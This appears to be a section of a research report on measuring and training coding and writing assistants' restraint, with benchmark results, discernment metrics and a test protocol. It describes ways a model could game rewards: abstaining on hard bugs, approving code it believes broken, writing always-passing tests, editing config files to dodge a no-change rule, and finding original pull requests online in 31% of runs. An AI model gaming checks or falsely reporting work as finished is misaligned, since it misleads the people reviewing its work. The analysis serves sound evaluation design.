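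The right share of no-change examples in training is unknown. About 30% of the cases in the documentation benchmark by Liu and colleagues need no change. The share may be higher in real projects, and Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 finding by Cavalcanti and colleagues that duplicates can make up to 49% of bug reports. But matching the real share may not train the best model, because the grammar model missed more errors as the share of correct sentences grew. According to Karpo and Chernodub, that model did best when the share of unedited examples increased gradually during training. A coding model could likewise learn to make repairs before it learns when to leave code unchanged.

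The training data should also include the model's own work. Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained on a fixed set of answers got better at correcting those answers but worse at correcting new ones it wrote itself. An assistant that has practiced only on other people's drafts might still rewrite its own finished work.

### How a model could exploit a reward for doing nothing

Doing nothing is easy, so a model may learn to do it for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model earns 1 point for repairing broken code or leaving sound code unchanged, and 0 otherwise. Let *b* be the chance that the code is broken and *f* the chance that the model can repair it if it is. Leaving the code alone is worth 1 − *b* and editing is worth *b*·*f*, so the model should edit only if

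*b* > 1/(1 + *f*).

If the model can fix only 20% of bugs of a certain kind, it should edit only when it is more than 83% sure there is a bug. When it is 80% sure, it gets more reward by approving code it believes is broken. The reward would therefore train the model to abstain too often on the hardest bugs.

A penalty *m* for leaving broken code unchanged lowers the threshold to 1/(1 + *f* + *m*), which is 45% for *m* = 1 and 24% for *m* = 3. If the penalty is too large, the model starts making needless edits again. It may be better to let the model report a fault it can't fix, and to reward a correct report more than a failed repair but less than a successful one. The model would then have no reason to call the code finished just because the bug is hard to fix.

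A model could also learn shortcuts that happen to work in the training data. If sound programs are tidier than broken ones, or always have a recent repair in their version history, the model can rely on those signs instead of checking the code. If it earns points for running a test before it abstains, it can write a test that always passes.

The definition of "no change" can also leave a loophole. Gloaguen and colleagues ignore changes to files without a code extension and to files whose paths mark them as tests when deciding whether an agent abstained. That is reasonable for a benchmark that allows new tests and documentation, but a model trained on the same rule could change how the program behaves by editing a configuration file and still be rewarded for making no change.

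## Measuring restraint and helpfulness together

A model trained too heavily for restraint may leave everything alone, and it would get full marks on a test made only of finished work. A model that edits everything would never miss a needed change on a test made only of faulty work. A fair test needs both kinds of work, and it has four possible outcomes because the model can edit either kind or leave it alone.

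| | Assistant changes the work | Assistant leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Work needs a change | Needed edit | Over-abstention |
| Work needs no change | Needless edit | Correct abstention |

Most coding benchmarks cover only the first row, while the main test in FixedBench, where someone has already fixed the reported bug, covers only the second. Mehta names the two rows with terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is how well an agent fixes a bug that exists, and specificity is how well it recognizes that there is nothing to fix.

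Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on one type of case if the other type is much more common. Of the 117 private cases in DOGBENCH, the documentation benchmark by Liu and colleagues, 82 needed an update. An agent that always wrote a patch would therefore be right 70.1% of the time, only 6 points below GPT-5.5's 76.1%.

The columns can also mislead, because an edit to faulty work may miss the fault. Sonnet 4.6 edited 29.3% of the failed repairs that Gloaguen and colleagues gave it, but fixed only 8.7% of the bugs. An agent may also leave work untouched without deciding to. On one real bug in Mehta's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its 250-step limit in all five runs, repeating the same search and reading commands without making an edit. Mehta therefore counts running out of steps separately from abstention.

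### Thresholds and discernment

An assistant can make fewer needless edits by requiring stronger evidence of a fault before it acts, but it will then also miss more real faults. Or it can get better at telling finished work from faulty work, which can reduce both kinds of error.

Suppose an assistant reads 100 finished drafts and 100 faulty ones, and rates from 1 to 5 how strongly it suspects that each one is faulty.

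| Suspicion | Finished drafts | Faulty drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 |

If the assistant edits every draft rated 3 or higher, it leaves 65 finished drafts and 25 faulty ones alone. Raising the threshold to 4 leaves 20 more finished drafts alone, but also 20 more faulty ones. Better discernment would move the ratings of finished drafts toward 1 and those of faulty drafts toward 5.

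A simple measure of discernment is

*D* = *A*(finished) − *A*(faulty),

where *A* is the share of each kind of work that the assistant leaves alone. In the example, *D* is 40 points at either threshold. An assistant that always edits scores zero, and so does one that never edits or one that tosses a coin. A perfect assistant scores 100. Extreme thresholds shrink *D*, which falls to 25 points if the assistant edits only the drafts rated 5, so a good test compares assistants at several thresholds.

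The next table shows the measure applied to FixedBench. The faulty work is code with a failed repair. The "Abstain or Fix" prompt includes an instruction to make no changes if the issue is gone.

| Model and prompt | Repaired code left alone | Partly repaired code left alone | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% | −5.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Abstain or Fix | 80.5% | 81.3% | −0.8 |
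| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Abstain or Fix | 88.5% | 93.6% | −5.1 |

Every value is negative, so the agents left broken code alone slightly more often than correct code. The margins of error are roughly 6 to 10 points, so only −16.8 is clearly below zero. The other three values are consistent with the agents not distinguishing between correct and broken code.

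The prompt acted mostly like a higher threshold. *D* moved closer to zero, but that is weak evidence of better discernment, since any agent that abstains on nearly everything has a *D* near zero.

The comparison is probably too harsh on the agents, because the failed repairs all involve bugs that a weaker model could not fix. Comparing the failed repairs with correct repairs of the same bugs would remove this problem.

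Some of the failed repairs may also be acceptable. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because programmers write them to validate one specific change. But this seems to be rare in SWE-bench Verified, the source of these tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had project maintainers review patches that had failed the benchmark's tests on 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue (METR, 2026).

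Agents showed much better discernment in DOGBENCH, where *D* ranged from 24.9 points for GPT-5.5 to 67.0 for GLM 5.2. Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.0 there, so its poor result in FixedBench doesn't show that it lacks discernment in general. A failed repair is a particularly hard case because the code already contains a plausible attempt at the requested change.

### Putting a cost on each error

A team can't choose between the Abstain and Fix prompts from discernment alone. The choice also depends on how much of its work is finished and how serious each error is. Suppose a team sends 100 bug reports to Sonnet 4.6. Thirty are about code that someone has repaired, and 70 are about code with a failed repair. At the rates in FixedBench, the rounded results would be as follows.

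| Result per 100 reports | Bug report only | Abstain or Fix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless edits to repaired code | 10.5 | 5.9 | −4.7 |
| Broken code left alone | 49.5 | 56.9 | +7.4 |
| Edits that leave the bug in place | 14.4 | 8.9 | −5.5 |
| Successful repairs | 6.1 | 4.2 | −1.9 |

The prompt causes more wrong decisions about whether to edit than it prevents, because it adds 7.4 wrong abstentions and prevents 4.7 needless edits.

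If the team counts lost repairs instead, the prompt looks better. Most of the extra abstentions replace edits that would have failed, so the team loses only 1.9 repairs. The prompt is then worth using unless one repair is worth more than avoiding about 2.5 needless edits. If failed edits waste as much review time as needless ones, the team can count both as bad edits. The prompt prevents 10.2 of these, so it is worth using unless one repair is worth more than avoiding about 5.4 bad edits. A programmer who can reject a bad patch in two minutes but needs an hour to fix the bug would still do better without the prompt.

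Neither count includes what happens after the agent stops. If the agent reports that a broken program works, someone may close the bug report and nobody will look again. A failed patch goes to a reviewer, who may notice that the bug is still there. The drop in repairs is within the margin of error, so the true loss could be larger or close to zero.

In general, let *s* be the share of work that is finished, *w*ₑ the cost of a needless edit and *w*ₐ the cost of a wrong abstention. The expected cost per request is

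*s*·(1 − *A*(finished))·*w*ₑ + (1 − *s*)·*A*(faulty)·*w*ₐ.

The prompt raises Sonnet 4.6's abstention rate by 15.5 points on finished work and by 10.6 points on unfinished work. If a wrong abstention is as bad as a needless edit, the prompt helps only when more than 41% of the work is finished. If a wrong abstention is three times as bad, the threshold is 67%. Ordinary bugs that nobody has tried to fix should make little difference to whether the prompt is worth using, because Sonnet 4.6 solved about as many of them with it as without it.

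A single combined score has some such weighting built in. DOGBENCH's main score is the harmonic mean

*C* = 2*QN*/(*Q* + *N*),

where *Q* is the average quality of the documentation an agent delivers when an update is needed, counting a missed update as zero, and *N* is its rate of correct abstention. An agent that always edits has an *N* of zero, and one that never edits has a *Q* of zero, so both score zero. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest *Q* of the seven agents, at 42.0, but the lowest combined score, 34.0, because it abstained correctly only 28.6% of the time.

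But the harmonic mean also rewards random abstention. An agent that wrote patches as good as GPT-5.5's but tossed a coin to decide whether to submit them would have a *Q* of 21.8 and an *N* of 50, for a score of about 30, close to GPT-5.5's actual score. A combined score is convenient for ranking agents, but readers need both error rates to know how an agent behaves.

### How to tell that a draft is finished

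All these figures depend on correct labels, and one person's approval doesn't reliably show that work is finished. METR asked four maintainers to review AI-written patches along with 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers, who didn't know which patches came from people, accepted only 68% of the human ones, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

The conditions were artificial, since the maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks or discuss changes with the programmer. They also judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to acceptance, so many of their objections were probably minor. Still, these are the same kind of patches that FixedBench treats as complete repairs, so another maintainer might have requested some of the edits it counts as needless.

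Wrong labels make discernment look worse than it is. Suppose a share *e*₁ of the work labeled finished actually needs a change, and a share *e*₂ of the work labeled faulty doesn't. If the assistant treats mislabeled work like other work of its true kind, the measured value is

*D*(measured) = (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂)·*D*(true).

If 10% of each label were wrong, a perfect assistant would score 80 instead of 100. But wrong labels can't turn a positive score negative unless the two error rates add up to more than 100%, so they are unlikely to explain the negative scores in FixedBench.

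For prose, agreement among several editors is much stronger evidence that a draft is finished than one editor's approval. Suppose 30 of 100 drafts are finished, and each editor approves 90% of the finished ones and 30% of the faulty ones. A single editor would approve 27 finished drafts and 21 faulty ones, so 56% of the approvals would be right. If three editors all had to approve, about 22 finished drafts and 2 faulty ones would pass, raising that figure to 92%. This assumes that the editors' mistakes are independent, but they may make the same ones. No number of editors could work out from the Millbrook summary alone whether the school has evidence about absences. Editors therefore need to know the facts behind the text, who will read it and what it is for.

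Another method is a blind comparison. A skilled editor tries to improve the draft, then other readers see both versions unlabeled and in random order, and choose the better one or call a tie. If the edited version wins no more often than the original, the draft is probably finished. An assistant's failure to improve a draft would be weaker evidence, because a better editor might have succeeded. It takes about 200 judgments to reliably distinguish a 60% preference from an even split, so this method suits a collection of drafts better than a single notice. Under the break-even rule, a small preference also may not justify the work of checking the edit.

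Researchers can also record which edits authors keep and which they undo. Authors know what they meant, and this evidence is easy to collect. But an author may keep an edit out of trust or because undoing it takes effort. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by mixing in neutral word swaps, with the participants' consent to such a study. If authors keep 70% of the swaps and 75% of the assistant's edits, the second figure is little evidence that the edits were valuable.

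### What model judges may get wrong

Language models can judge far more drafts than editors can, but they may favor text because it is longer or visibly revised. In Wu and colleagues' study of abstracts, Gemini consistently preferred the tenth revision, which could mean either that the abstracts had improved or that Gemini favors heavily polished text.

Model judges can also miss padding. Liu and colleagues asked a judge to flag coherent documentation that contained little information, and it flagged 3.2% of the patches. When they told it to look for specific patterns, such as repeated points and unnecessary explanations, it flagged 7.6%. This suggests that the judge missed some padding the first time, though it may have flagged harmless text the second time. The result doesn't show that the judge rates longer patches higher.

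A scoring guide can favor length even if the judge doesn't. Many of the criteria in DOGBENCH give a point for including something useful, and the automatically generated guides tended to have more criteria than the ones the maintainers wrote, so a fuller patch has more chances to score. Liu and colleagues limit this by deducting points for invented or unsafe content and capping a patch at 60 out of 100 if it has a critical fault.

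Model judges seem more dependable on narrow questions. In a check of 330 criteria, DOGBENCH's judge agreed with the human verdict on 93.9%, although one of the researchers had settled cases where the human verdicts differed. A judge should also give its verdict without proposing edits, because in Jin and Chen's tests, models judged correct code more harshly when they were asked to correct it.

To measure a judge's preference for revised text directly, researchers can show the judge two copies of the same draft, label one "revised" and vary which copy comes first. If the judge picks the "revised" copy 65% of the time, the label alone has raised the rate 15 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. To test for a preference for length, they can pair each draft with a longer version that repeats the same information. A judge that shows either preference shouldn't decide which drafts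 are finished.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Passing tests is a lower standard than satisfying a project's maintainers. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after adjusting for how often they rejected human ones. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to respond to the reviews, so current agents may do better.

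Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has a benchmark called FrontierCode that grades patches by this higher standard. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write the tasks and decided what they would accept. A patch that fails any requirement designated a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of everything it gets right.

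One type of criterion measures restraint. Lu and colleagues write that a good pull request "should exercise restraint." The check can limit which files the agent edits and how many lines it changes, and a language model can check whether the changes stay within a particular function. A large patch can fail even if the program works.

A strict limit could also reject a good solution that the maintainer didn't think of. To check for this, each task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and sees whether it passes. The author also tries to pass with an incomplete solution, as a lazy programmer might.

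Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) mostly keeps this method but has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. When it came out in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Grok 4.7 28.6% and Kimi K3 17.7%. These scores combine correctness, design and scope, so they don't show how much any model lost by over-editing.

The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. If a reported bug also exists in a related part of the program, Cognition expects the agent to find and fix both. FixedBench counts such wider fixes as failures, but the two rules are compatible because the reported bug still exists in Cognition's benchmark and has already been fixed in FixedBench. Still, a model trained to look for related bugs might keep doing so after it finds that the reported one is fixed. A test of restraint should therefore include cases where the wider fix is right, or it will penalize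 thorough agents unfairly.

FrontierCode 2.0 also provides evidence that accepted work may not be finished. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and reviewers often found that the accepted change had missed unusual cases. In one audit, an agent found a security vulnerability in a project's own code.

FrontierCode measures how restrained an agent is when making a change, and its reference solutions all change the code. The same maintainers could write tasks in which the right answer is to change nothing, and treat any edit to working code as a blocker. For these tasks, they would have to drop the existing check that the agent's new tests fail on the original code, because a correct test should pass if the code is finished.

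### A test protocol

A practical test could use 200 drafts or programs, each in three versions, like the matched sets suggested for training data. The Millbrook summary might have the following versions.

| Version | Sentence about absences | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | None | Leave the summary alone |
| Faulty | "The monitors will cut absences." | Soften or question the claim |
| Partly repaired | "The monitors will help cut absences," with a note that someone has corrected the claim | Soften or question the claim |

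The third version catches assistants that trust any sign of a recent repair.

Before the evaluation, several editors or maintainers should confirm the labels. For code, the tests should fail on the faulty versions and pass on the finished one. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur recommend also testing what an edit should preserve. They found an EDIT-Bench test that gave the sum of four squares as 5 instead of 7, so seven models that gave the right answer failed it.

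Each version should go to the assistant in a new conversation with several different requests:

- "Improve this."
- "Fix any problems in this."
- "Is this ready to send?"
- "Improve this if it needs it. If not, tell me it's ready."

The last request explicitly allows the assistant to make no change, and the other three show what it does without that permission. With three versions and four requests, each draft needs 12 replies. Mehta recommends running every task at least three times, so 200 drafts need at least 7,200 replies. Adding drafts would usually be more informative than adding runs, because in Mehta's tests an agent usually solved a given bug in all five runs or in none.

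For every reply, researchers should record separately whether the assistant changed the work and whether it fixed or correctly described the fault. They can then credit an assistant that leaves the summary alone but asks the school for evidence about absences, and avoid crediting one that changes "drowsy" to "sleepy" but leaves the false promise in. They should put crashes and runs that reach the step limit in a separate category.

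The results should then give, for each request:

- the share of finished work that the assistant changed
- the share of faulty and partly repaired work in which it neither fixed nor described the fault, with separate figures for the two versions
- the size of its edits, measured as excess edit distance for successful repairs and as plain edit distance for finished work
- the quality of its reasons for changing the work or leaving it alone

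With 200 drafts, each error rate would have a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points, and halving that would take four times as many drafts. The three versions of a draft are closely related, so researchers should treat them as one group when calculating these margins. If they want a combined score, they should decide how much weight to give each error before seeing the results.

A good reason is specific and true, and it fits the version the assistant read. To test this, researchers can give a grader the assistant's reasons and both the finished and faulty versions, then ask which version each reason describes. A reason such as "clear and well organized" would fit both, so the grader would be right only about half the time. A reason such as "The summary promises fewer absences but gives no evidence" fits only the faulty version.

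Before using the test, its designers should try to beat it with simple tricks, such as always editing, never editing, or approving anything with a recent repair. They should also keep some drafts private and block access to the originals. In an early version of DOGBENCH, models found the original pull request online in 31% of runs.
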